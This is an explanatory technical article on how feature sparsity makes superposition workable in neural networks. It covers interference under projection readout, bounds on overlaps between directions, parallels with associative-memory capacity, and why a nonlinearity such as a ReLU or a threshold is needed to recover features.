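# How feature sparsity enables superposition: interference between rarely active features under projection readout

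## What it means to store features as directions and read them by projection

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed it to explain why single neurons in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. It is now a central idea in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break a network's computation into parts a person can understand. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other when a later layer reads one of them. The usual explanation of why superposition works anyway is that features are sparse, meaning that very few of them are present on any one input.

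### Activations as a sum of directions

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers at a given layer are its activations, and m activations form a vector h in m-dimensional space. Researchers call each number a neuron if the layer applies an activation function to it separately.

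A feature is a property of the input that the network represents with a value, which is zero when the property is absent. For example, the feature "this text is in French" might have a value of 1 for an article from a Paris newspaper and 0 for an English recipe. It is harder to say which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the standard reference on the subject, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose properties to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The mathematics of reading a feature uses only its value, so it doesn't depend on which definition is chosen.

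Suppose there are n features with values x₁, …, xₙ. Each feature i has a feature direction wᵢ, which is a vector in the same m-dimensional space as the activations. When the feature is active (when its value is not zero), it adds its direction to the activations, scaled by its value:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

If a text's only features are that it is in French and mentions a dog, then h = w_French + w_dog. Elhage and colleagues studied this additive model, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) stated it formally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey of the theory on both works.

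In a toy model, the equation holds by construction. For a trained network it is a conjecture, called the linear representation hypothesis, and even its supporters claim only that it holds approximately. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect linearity. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in a single step. The hypothesis covers only the map from features to activations. The computation of a feature from the input, such as deciding from raw characters whether a text is in French, can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

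Two directions are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m nonzero vectors that are all orthogonal to one another. Suppose a weighted sum of such vectors, c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + …, equals zero. The dot product of that sum with any one of them, wⱼ, is cⱼ(wⱼ · wⱼ), because every other term vanishes. This product must be zero, and wⱼ is nonzero, so cⱼ must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and an m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent vectors.

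So if n is larger than m, at least one pair of features overlaps, though Shi and colleagues point out that the count alone does not force every feature to overlap with another. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the example of a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces) and 768 dimensions in the vector that carries information between its layers. If the model has a feature for nearly every token, most of those features must overlap with others.

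Sharing also means that the activations alone don't determine the feature values. With n > m directions, the equation for h has n unknowns but only m components, so infinitely many combinations of feature values produce the same activation vector. Recovering the original values requires additional information about them.

### Reading one feature, and what comes with it

The simplest way to get a feature's value back out of h is to take a dot product. A projection readout estimates xᵢ as vᵢ · h, where vᵢ is a readout direction. Substituting the sum for h and separating out the term for feature i gives

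vᵢ · h = (vᵢ · wᵢ) xᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, with the sum running over every j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the part of the readout that comes from features other than the one being read. A readout that uses the feature's own direction, with vᵢ = wᵢ, is a tied readout. If the directions also have length 1, the formula becomes

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

which is the true value plus an error. Each contribution to the error is a product of an overlap, wᵢ · wⱼ, which the weights of the network fix once and for all, and a value, xⱼ, which changes from input to input.

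Suppose the directions for "French" and "mentions a dog" have length 1 and an overlap of 0.1, and that every active feature has value 1. An English text about a dog has a French value of 0, but its French readout is 0.1. A French text about a dog has a French readout of 1.1. If a French text has five other active features, each with an overlap of 0.1 with the French direction, the readout rises to 1.5. If two of those five overlaps are −0.1 instead, the readout is 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, because positive and negative interference partly cancel. As Elhage and colleagues note in a caption, projection produces interference on the readouts of other features even when only one feature is active, as in the English text, and the network has to tolerate or filter it.

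With orthogonal directions, every overlap is zero and the tied readout is exact on every input. When n is greater than m, no choice of readout directions can achieve this. For all n readouts to be exact whatever the feature values, the matrix of dot products vᵢ · wⱼ would have to be the n × n identity, which has rank n, but a matrix of dot products between vectors in m dimensions has rank at most m. Better readout directions can reduce the error, sometimes by a lot, but they cannot eliminate it for arbitrary feature values. The remaining question is whether the feature values that occur in practice are arbitrary.

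### Sparsity and superposition

Sparsity means that each feature is zero on most inputs. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, assumed for simplicity to be the same for all features, and let k be the number active on one input. With n features, k averages np, whether or not the features are independent. For example, if n = 10,000 and p = 0.001, an average of ten features are active per input.

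The word does double duty in the literature, sometimes for small p and sometimes for small k, and the two can come apart. Ten million features with the same p of 0.001 would give 10,000 active at once. (Elhage and colleagues use a third convention, in which S is the probability that a feature is zero, so their S is 1 − p and "high sparsity" means a p close to zero.)

Elhage and colleagues support the assumption that features are sparse with everyday examples. Most positions in a photograph do not contain a horizontal edge or a dog's head, and most tokens in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Language models also contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. These examples are plausible, but they are not measurements. Sparsity also depends on how narrowly features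 are defined. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a library, where "this book is in English" can be a sparse feature but "language" cannot, since every book has one. Assuming sparsity therefore means assuming many narrow features instead of a few broad ones.

With sparsity in hand, superposition can have a proper definition. Prieto and colleagues require two things of a set of features:

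- Interference: every feature in the set has a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature in the set.
- Recoverability: a single decoder, meaning any function from activations back to feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance.

They measure recovery by the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for,

Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²] / Var[xᵢ]

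where x̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate and E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the feature's average value scores 0. The tolerance ε sets the bar at 1 − ε. Because the score is an average, a decoder can pass while failing badly on some inputs, provided they are rare enough.

The second condition excludes overlap that simply loses information. Elhage and colleagues use a looser algebraic test, which any set of linearly dependent directions passes, so two features stored along exactly the same direction count as superposed. But h then contains only the sum x₁ + x₂. If both features take the values 0 and 1 and are equally common, no decoder can tell which is active when only one is. The first condition can hold even for m features or fewer, because a network can use overlapping directions when it has room for orthogonal ones. The case of interest is n greater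 than m, where overlap is unavoidable and the open question is whether the features' values can still be recovered.

Note also that the definition allows any decoder at all. A projection readout is one candidate, and a rather weak one.

### Neurons that respond to several features

Neurons that are hard to explain simply are common, but they don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases. Some neurons in vision models respond to both dice and poetry, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

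A small example shows why polysemantic neurons do not settle the matter. Take two features and two neurons, and start with each feature on its own neuron: w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. They become

w₁ = (1/√2, 1/√2) and w₂ = (−1/√2, 1/√2)

and the two neurons carry (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Each neuron now depends on both features, and anyone who studied the neurons one at a time would call them both polysemantic. Yet the dot product of the two directions is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. Projecting onto w₁ gives half of (x₁ − x₂) plus half of (x₁ + x₂), which is x₁ exactly, with no interference from the other feature. The rotation has lost nothing, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron.

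Shi and colleagues use this case to explain why the definition refers to feature directions rather than neurons. Rotation preserves the dot products between directions but changes the responses of individual neurons, which depend on the choice of axes. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic, but polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer that has enough neurons for all its features. Showing superposition therefore requires counting features or measuring their overlaps, and both require knowing what the features are.

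### Where the argument came from

The idea that a few overlapping components can describe each input is older than its use for artificial networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, small image patterns that need not be orthogonal. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few patterns from a large set are enough to describe any given image. Their algorithm searched for patterns that would reconstruct the images accurately while keeping most weights near zero. It found localized, oriented patterns much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

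To find each pattern's weight, their algorithm starts with a projection, the dot product of the pattern and the image, which is a tied readout. It then subtracts the current weights of the patterns, each multiplied by its overlap with the pattern being read, and pulls the result towards zero. Over repeated steps, this computes and removes the interference. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), notes that when there are more patterns than dimensions, the map from image to weights is no longer purely linear.

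Twenty years later, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) applied the same mathematics to language in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. They concluded that the embedding vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have had (the garment, the drawn match, the act of tying), with more frequent senses weighted more heavily. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into single made-up words, trained embeddings on the altered text, and compared the results with the predicted sums. For one standard embedding method, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000. Sparse coding then recovered approximate senses using about 2,000 shared directions. Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference to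 superposition in artificial networks that they know of. It is good evidence that meanings add as vectors, but it provides little evidence about projection, because an optimization procedure again recovered the senses, and a single layer of a network has no such procedure.

The argument in its present form takes up one parenthetical sentence of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Superposition has a cost, Elhage and colleagues write, but sparsity greatly reduces it, since "sparse features are rarely active to interfere with each other", and nonlinear activation functions make it possible to filter out small amounts of noise. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

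1. Few features are active at once: on a typical input, k is much smaller than n.
2. The overlaps between different feature directions are small.
3. Only active features interfere.
4. Therefore the interference on any one readout is a sum of few terms, each of them small, and so is itself small.
5. What interference remains can be filtered out, which leaves the feature's value recoverable.

The first step is a claim about data, and the second is a claim about geometry, which depends on how many nearly orthogonal directions fit into m dimensions. The third follows from the additive model, since a feature with value zero contributes nothing to h. The fourth is meant to follow from the first three, though "few" and "small" are not yet quantified. The fifth adds a nonlinear operation after the dot product, which no projection can provide.

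## How overlap and rarity set the size of interference

Interference on a readout is a sum of overlaps, each multiplied by the value of an active feature. Its size therefore depends on how small the overlaps between n directions in m dimensions can be, and on how the terms add up when several features are active at once.

### How small the overlaps can be

As a baseline, two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m. To derive this, we can fix one vector, wᵢ, and draw the other, wⱼ, uniformly from all directions. If the first coordinate axis points along wᵢ, the overlap wᵢ · wⱼ is the first coordinate of wⱼ. The squares of wⱼ's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the squared overlap averages 1/m. The overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. In 1,000 dimensions, its typical size is about 0.032, which corresponds to an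 angle of about 88 degrees.

Careful placement can do better than chance, but only up to a point. Arrange the dot products of n unit-length directions in an n × n matrix, with wᵢ · wⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are all 1 and add up to n, so the eigenvalues of the matrix also add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squared entries of a symmetric matrix have the same total as its squared eigenvalues, and if m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m. Taking away the n ones on the diagonal leaves

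Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m, with the sum running over all i and j that differ.

The minimum occurs when the m eigenvalues are equal. Mathematicians call a set of n unit directions with this property a unit-norm tight frame (*Low coherence unit norm tight frames*, 2018). For any unit vector, the squared dot products with the n directions sum to n/m, but the directions can still be bunched together.

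There are n(n − 1) terms in the sum, so the average squared overlap is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). The largest squared overlap cannot be below the average, which gives the Welch bound on the coherence of the set:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.030. Random directions have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.032, so even the best arrangement would lower the typical overlap by only about 5%. The largest overlap among the 50 million pairs in a random set of this size is likely to be much higher, around 0.18.

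A set of directions reaches the Welch bound only if it is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same size. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane achieve this, with every overlap equal to −1/2. Five directions in a regular pentagon, an example from Shi and colleagues, reach the minimum total of 7.5, but their overlaps are 0.31 between neighbours and −0.81 between the rest. The largest overlap size is therefore 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61. For larger sets, overlaps of equal size are often impossible. According to *A Delsarte-Style Proof of the Bukh-Cox Bound* (2019), no such set has more than m² members, even with complex coordinates, and which sets exist at sizes up to m² is in general an open question.

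Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) prove in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that the limit on total overlap still holds with separate readout directions, provided that each readout has a gain of 1, so that vᵢ · wᵢ = 1. The matrix of dot products vᵢ · wⱼ still has rank at most m and a diagonal that adds up to n, which is enough to give the same lower limit, n(n − m)/m. Without the gain condition, shrinking vᵢ could make the interference as small as desired, but it would shrink the signal by the same factor, so the lower limit applies to interference relative to signal.

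Borobia and colleagues also checked how close real sets of directions come to this floor. They took 40 matrices from released models, 24 from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set) and 16 from the weights of a single language model. For each matrix, they calculated the lowest mean squared interference that any linear readout with a gain of 1 could achieve, then divided it by the floor. This ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for random sets of matching shapes, and between 1.0055 and 1.2018 for the 40 trained matrices.

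The trained directions are thus slightly worse than random ones. The largest excess, 20% in the mean square, would make typical interference about 10% larger, so a calculation with random directions estimates the average reasonably well. It is less accurate for individual features, because a few of them account for much of the excess. A tied readout also can't do better than the best linear one. For a second set of autoencoders, trained on a randomly initialized copy of one small language model, the ratio of the mean square to its random value stayed below 1.007. This suggests that the excess comes from what the model learned, though the comparison covers only that model.

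### Why so many directions fit

For a fixed m, the Welch bound never exceeds 1/√m, however large n becomes, but the smallest achievable largest overlap does. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009) describes a family of bounds that Welch derived, and the next one requires a largest overlap of at least about 1.19/√m when n is very large. The minimum still rises slowly enough with n that a very large number of directions can stay nearly orthogonal.

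Large overlaps between random directions are extremely rare. An overlap is a sum of m small products, one for each coordinate, and it can be large only if far more of them have one sign than the other. The probability that it exceeds t in size is at most 2e^(−mt²/2). A set of n directions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds t is less than n²e^(−mt²/2). If n = e^(mt²/4), that probability is less than 1, so some set of n directions has no such pair. For a fixed t, the number of directions that can keep every overlap within t therefore grows at least exponentially with m.

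With a tolerance of t = 0.2, this argument guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the count. The tolerance matters just as much as the dimension. With t = 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, the formula guarantees only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 orthogonal ones available. The guarantee is useful only when mt² is large.

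*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random directions of this kind to show that a layer can store exponentially many features. But an input with several active features produces a sum of directions, and Shi and colleagues point out that keeping every pair of directions nearly orthogonal is not enough to guarantee that the features' values can be recovered from that sum.

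### Adding up the interference

Now let the inputs vary while the directions stay fixed. Suppose that the features are independent and that each is active with probability p. Let b be the mean of an active feature's value, and s its root mean square, so that b = s = 1 for a binary feature. Counting the inputs on which it is zero, feature j has a mean of pb and a mean square of ps², and its variance is ps² − p²b². The interference on the tied readout of feature i is the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ over the other features, which gives

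mean = pb Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)

variance = (ps² − p²b²) Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The variances add in this simple way because the features are independent (correlated features contribute extra terms). When p is small, p²b² is negligible. For random directions the n squared overlaps add up to about n/m, so the variance is about ps²n/m. Since np is k, the average number active, the standard deviation is

noise ≈ s√(k/m)

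Interference typically grows with the square root of k, the number of active features, because contributions of mixed sign mostly cancel. Each contribution has size about s/√m, so if all k had the same sign, they would add up to ks/√m. With 100 binary features active in 1,000 dimensions, that would be 3.2, more than three times the signal. With mixed signs, the total is typically about 0.32. A guarantee for every sparse input has to allow for the rare case in which all the signs agree.

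No other arrangement does much better on average. The bound on total squared overlap implies that Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², averaged over the features i, is at least (n − m)/m. Replacing n/m with this minimum multiplies the noise by √(1 − m/n), which is 0.95 when there are ten times as many features as dimensions and closer to 1 when that ratio is higher.

The noise depends on how k compares with m, and the number of features n affects it only through k. The usual argument starts instead from k being much smaller than n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a typical version and adds that the overlaps should be balanced. That requirement is right, because balance makes the terms cancel, but the ratio of k to n does not determine whether the noise is small. With p = 0.001, one feature in a thousand is active on average, whatever the value of n. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, 10,000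 such features produce noise of 0.1, and ten million produce noise of 3.2. Making features rarer therefore reduces the noise only if their number does not grow in proportion.

Borobia and colleagues prove that the average squared interference depends on the distribution of the features only through their mean squares and the averages of products of pairs. For example, one feature might be +1 or −1 on 1% of inputs and another +0.1 or −0.1 on every input, with random signs in both cases. Both have a mean square of 0.01, so they add the same average squared interference to the other readouts. Rarity therefore reduces this average only by making a feature's mean square smaller. It also makes the feature's own variance smaller, so the average error relative to that variance does not improve.

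Rarity does change how the interference varies between inputs. The feature that is always on disturbs every readout slightly on every input, while the rare one usually has no effect but occasionally disturbs the readouts ten times as much.

### A constant offset

The mean interference is zero if a feature's value is negative as often as it is positive. But many features cannot have negative values. A feature for French text, for example, is positive when the text is in French and zero otherwise. For such features b is positive, so the mean, pb Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ), is zero only if the positive and negative overlaps cancel.

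With random directions, the n overlaps with wᵢ have mixed signs and nearly cancel. Their sum has size √(n/m), so for binary features the offset is about p√(n/m). That is √p times the noise, or about 3% of it when p = 0.001.

The offset is much larger if the directions all share a component. If their overlaps average c instead of zero, the offset is kbc, which grows in proportion to k instead of its square root. With 100 binary features active and c = 0.03, the offset is 3, even though an overlap of 0.03 is common between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

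Such an offset is nearly always upward. The dot products between all pairs of directions, including each direction with itself, sum to the squared length of w₁ + … + wₙ, which cannot be negative. The average overlap between different directions is therefore at least −1/(n − 1), which is close to zero for large n.

Subtracting a constant offset from the readout removes it for every input, but the correction is incomplete if the number of active features varies. When k averages 100 and the features are independent, the number of active features typically varies by about 10 in either direction. Each additional active feature adds c to the readout, so with c = 0.03 the readout still varies by about 0.3 after the subtraction, which is as much as the random noise.

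### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

In an example with n = 10,000 binary features that have random directions in m = 1,000 dimensions, a feature counts as present when its tied readout is above 0.5, halfway between the correct values of 0 and 1. On an input with exactly k active features, the activation vector h is a sum of k nearly orthogonal unit vectors, so its length is about √k. An inactive feature's readout is the projection of h onto a random direction that is independent of h, so its size is about √k × 1/√m. This is the same √(k/m) as before, now for a single input, and in 1,000 dimensions the readout's distribution is very close to normal.

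| Features active (k) | Noise | Inactive features above 0.5 | Active features below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.003 | almost none |
| 100 | 0.32 | 565 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2,800 | 310 |

With 10 features active, the threshold is five standard deviations above zero. An inactive feature's readout exceeds it with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the 9,990 inactive features produce roughly one false detection per 350 inputs. With 100 active, the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and 94 of the active features exceed it, along with about 565 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 1 would reduce the false detections to about eight but miss half of the active features. With 1,000 active, the noise is as large as the signal, and thresholding is close to useless.

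Between the first row and the second, the noise roughly triples while the number of false detections grows about 200,000-fold. Because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply, the readouts go from almost perfect to poor over a fairly narrow range of k.

If each feature is instead active independently with p = 0.001, the average number active is still 10, but some inputs have 15 or 20. The average number of false detections per input is then about 0.06, twenty times the figure for exactly 10 active features, and most of them come from inputs with unusually many active features. Using the average k therefore underestimates how often a threshold fails.

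The total number of features has a much weaker effect. With exactly 10 active, increasing the total from 10,000 to ten million leaves the noise at 0.1 but raises the expected number of false detections to about three, because a thousand times as many readouts could go wrong. Each of the ten million features would have to be active on only one input in a million to keep the number active at 10.

Noise of a given size can cause very different numbers of errors depending on how the overlaps are distributed. Borobia and colleagues describe a set of directions made of several identical copies of the m coordinate axes. This set is a tight frame, so its total squared overlap is the lowest possible, slightly below that of random directions. In the example, each axis would serve ten features. Every active feature would give its nine duplicates a readout of at least 1, so an input with 10 active features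 would typically have about 90 false detections, compared with 0.003 for random directions. No decoder could tell the duplicates apart. A low total is useful only if it consists of many small overlaps, which requires every pair of directions to be nearly orthogonal.

### The same calculation in associative memory

Researchers modelling memory in networks of simple neurons made this calculation decades before anyone applied it to features in trained networks. An associative memory stores patterns of activity in the connections between its units and should reproduce a whole pattern when given part of it. Because all the patterns share the same connections, recalling one also brings in contributions from the others, called crosstalk.

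In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969) proposed one of the first such models, in which each connection is either on or off. Storing a pattern turns on the connection between every two units that are active in it. During recall, a unit responds only if it has an "on" connection from every active unit. To keep the parallel with features clear, let m be the number of units, n the number of stored patterns, and p the fraction of units active in each pattern.

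Two given units are both active in a pattern with a probability of about p², so after n patterns the fraction of connections that are on is about 1 − e^(−np²). A unit outside the pattern responds by mistake only if all pm of its connections from the active units happen to be on. If half of all connections are on, the probability of this is 2^(−pm), and to keep the number of mistakes among m units at about one, pm must be about log₂ m. The condition that half the connections are on means that np² = ln 2. Combining the two gives

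n ≈ (ln 2) m²/(log₂ m)²

With 10,000 units, this is about 390,000 patterns, each with 13 active units.

*A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (2015) reports a capacity of the same order, m²/(log m)², for another sparse model. The standard Hopfield model, whose patterns have about half of the units active, has a capacity of m/(2 log m), or about 540 patterns for 10,000 units. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) studies versions of the Willshaw model in which units interact in groups larger than pairs.

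All the connections in the Willshaw model have the same sign, so its crosstalk never cancels. In 1988, Tsodyks and Feigel'man analysed a model that is closer to superposition because its connections can be positive or negative. Each stored pattern changes the connection between two units by the product of their activities (0 or 1), after subtracting p from each. When the network receives one of the patterns, about pm units are active. The signal is the difference that this pattern's own contribution makes between the input to a unit in the pattern and the input to a unit outside it, which is also about pm.

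The other n patterns contribute crosstalk. Each of them adds one term for each of the pm active units, and each term is a product of two independent quantities with mean zero and variance about p. The npm terms therefore have a total variance of about nmp³. Dividing the standard deviation by the signal gives

√(nmp³)/(pm) = √(np/m)

This is the same expression as √(k/m), with np standing for the number of stored patterns in which a given unit is active. Crosstalk in a memory comes from other patterns stored in the connections, while interference in superposition comes from other features of the current input. In both cases the unwanted terms have mixed signs, and the ratio of these terms to units determines the noise.

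Subtracting p removes the constant offset. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky showed how much this matters in *Information storage in neural networks with low levels of activity* (1987), which applied the original Hopfield connections to patterns whose units are mostly inactive. Such patterns agree on most of their inactive units, so their overlaps do not average to zero. The network could retrieve only a handful of patterns, at most two if 5% of the units are active in each. Subtracting the average activity before storing the patterns restored the network's ability to retrieve them.

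The capacity follows from the noise. Only a fraction p of the units should be active, so the fraction that respond by mistake must be no larger than about p. With a threshold just below the signal, the tail of the normal distribution gives e^(−m/(2np)) ≈ p, and therefore

n ≈ m/(2p ln(1/p))

Networks can store more patterns when activity is rarer, with capacity almost inversely proportional to p. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) found that this relation fits the simulated capacities of seven learning rules well with a fitted constant in place of the 1/2. The constant is typically between 0.1 and 0.2, so the simulated networks store fewer patterns than the ideal calculation gives. When p is as small as (ln m)/m, the formula again gives a capacity of order m²/(ln m)², close to the quadratic scaling that *Computational principles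 of biological memory* (2015) gives for sparse patterns.

Sparse patterns each carry less information, however, so storing more of them does not store proportionally more information. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel distinguish two measures of capacity, the number of patterns and the number of bits per connection. Specifying which 13 of 10,000 units are active takes about 140 bits, while a pattern in which each unit is equally likely to be on or off takes 10,000. In 1980, Palm calculated a sparse limit of (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 bits per connection, for the Willshaw model, and the recent benchmark measured 0.37. The number of patterns can grow with the square of the number of units only because each sparse pattern uses so little of this fixed capacity.

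## Why the readout also needs a nonlinearity

In the associative memories, each unit compares its input with a threshold, which turns a noisy sum into a clean 0 or 1. A projection readout has no threshold, so it returns the signal plus all of the interference. Making the features rarer does not improve its accuracy by the usual measure.

### Why a linear readout gains nothing from sparsity

Suppose that the features are independent and all have the same variance, σ² = ps² − p²b². After we subtract the constant offset, the mean squared error of the tied readout of feature i is the variance of its interference:

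error = σ² Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², with the sum running over every j other than i.

Averaged over the features, the sum of squared overlaps is at least (n − m)/m. Dividing the error by the feature's own variance therefore gives

average relative error ≥ (n − m)/m

and p has dropped out, because rarity lowers the interference and the feature's own variance in the same proportion. The average R² is at most 2 − n/m, which is negative once there are more than twice as many features as dimensions. Beyond that point, the tied projection is on average a worse estimate than the feature's mean.

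Better readout directions lower the error, but the new limit doesn't contain p either. Apart from a constant, any linear readout turns the list of feature values x into Mx, where M is the n × n matrix of dot products vᵢ · wⱼ. Its rank is at most m, so there are at least n − m perpendicular unit vectors u, each a list of n feature values, for which Mu = 0. On each of them, the error matrix M − I gives −u, which has length 1. The squared entries of a matrix add up to the squared lengths of its outputs on any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared entries of M − I add up to at least n − m. The total error over all features is σ² times that sum, and therefore

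average relative error ≥ (n − m)/n.

Shi and colleagues give both limits and show that a tight frame reaches them, so its best linear readout has a lower error than its tied one by a factor of n/m. Most of that improvement is shrinkage. For a tight frame, the best linear readout is the tied one multiplied by m/n, plus a constant. With ten times as many features as dimensions, an active binary feature raises its own estimate by 0.1 instead of 1, and the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the signal is no clearer. The error is lower because every estimate stays close to the mean, but it is still 90% of the variance, only slightly better than guessing the mean.

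With a linear readout, the R² scores of all n features add up to at most m. A layer can reach that total by giving m features orthogonal directions and ignoring the rest, so superposition doesn't improve a linear readout by this measure. Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model as a baseline for their toy models, and it represented only the m most important features, however sparse the features were.

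Prieto and colleagues use the term "linear superposition" for features that meet the definition of superposition with a linear decoder. If n uncorrelated features in m dimensions each need an R² of at least 0.9 with such a decoder, then 0.9n can't exceed m, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions can hold at most 1,111 of them. Strongly correlated features can exceed this limit, because a few dimensions may capture most of their joint variation. Any larger set of uncorrelated features needs a nonlinear decoder.

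### A clear signal with a large squared error

This result seems to contradict the example of 10,000 binary features in 1,000 dimensions. With p = 0.001, an active feature's readout is 1, ten times the noise of about 0.1. Yet for random directions, the projection's relative error is about n/m = 10, meaning that its mean squared error is about ten times that of always guessing the mean.

Both statements are true because the feature is inactive on 999 inputs out of 1,000. Over 1,000 inputs with one activation, always guessing the mean of 0.001 is almost exactly right 999 times and wrong by nearly 1 once, for a total squared error of about 1. The projection is off by about 0.1 on every input, which gives a squared error of about 0.01 each time and 10 in total. The projection is far better on the one input where the feature is active, with a squared error of 0.01 against 1, but its small errors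 on the other 999 outweigh that advantage.

The errors are small and the gap between 0 and 1 is large, so a simple function of the readout can remove most of them. The usual choice in a neural network is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks normally add a constant, the bias, before applying it. For the same 10,000 features, these are the approximate errors of several readouts:

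| Readout | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Always the mean | 0.001 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.01 | −9 |
| Best linear readout | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Projection, then ReLU | 0.005 | −4 |
| Projection, bias of −0.3, then ReLU | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 1 if the projection exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.000006 | 0.994 |

The figure for the threshold comes from the 0.06 false detections per input, spread over 10,000 readouts. The last two scores improve as the features become rarer, while the others do not change.

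*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses a projection followed by a threshold. A threshold can separate the features correctly on a given input if every active feature has a higher readout than every inactive one. Active and inactive features need separate limits on interference, because all k active features interfere with an inactive feature, while only the other k − 1 interfere with an active one. Neither limit has to be tight, because a threshold of 0.5 recovers every binary feature exactly if every readout is off by less than 0.5, even though the projections may be poor estimates.

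However, applying an increasing function such as the ReLU to each readout separately does not raise the number of features that a layer can make linearly accessible, as Vompa notes, citing Garg, Kleinberg and Peng. Suppose a feature's readout is 0.7 on an input where the feature is inactive and 0.6 on an input where it is active. An increasing function can't give the first input a lower value than the second. It can discard small interference, which is enough to correct the average error, but it doesn't help on inputs where the interference is about as large as the signal.

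### Alternating and simultaneous interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between a pair of features. In alternating interference, only one feature is active, and the inactive feature's readout picks up part of it when it should be zero. In simultaneous interference, both are active and each shifts the other's readout. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, exactly one is active with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 2p when p is small, and both are active with probability p². With p = 0.001, alternating interference is about 2,000 times as common as simultaneous interference.

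The two kinds of interference also differ in how easily an activation function can remove them. If features A and B are binary with an overlap of 0.2, the tied readout of A is 0.2 when only B is active, 1 when only A is active and 1.2 when both are. To remove the alternating interference, the function must map 0.2 to 0 and keep 1 near 1, so it has to be flat at the low end. To remove the simultaneous interference, it must also give 1 and 1.2 the same output, so it has to be flat at the high end too. The ReLU is flat only at the low end, and the same is roughly true of the GELU, a smoothed version that many language models use. A threshold is flat at both ends, which explains its score in the table, but it can return only 0 or 1, so it loses the value of any feature that comes in degrees.

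Representing a feature reduces the error by an amount proportional to p, the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active. Unfiltered alternating interference adds error that is also proportional to p, so making features rarer shrinks both amounts together, as with a linear readout. Once a nonlinearity removes the alternating interference, the remaining error comes from simultaneous interference and is proportional to p², so the ratio of error removed to error added grows as 1/p. Gurnee and colleagues use this difference to explain why toy models rely more on superposition when features are rarer. They conclude that whether a model uses superposition depends mostly on the error from simultaneous interference, which is negligible when features are rare and uncorrelated enough.

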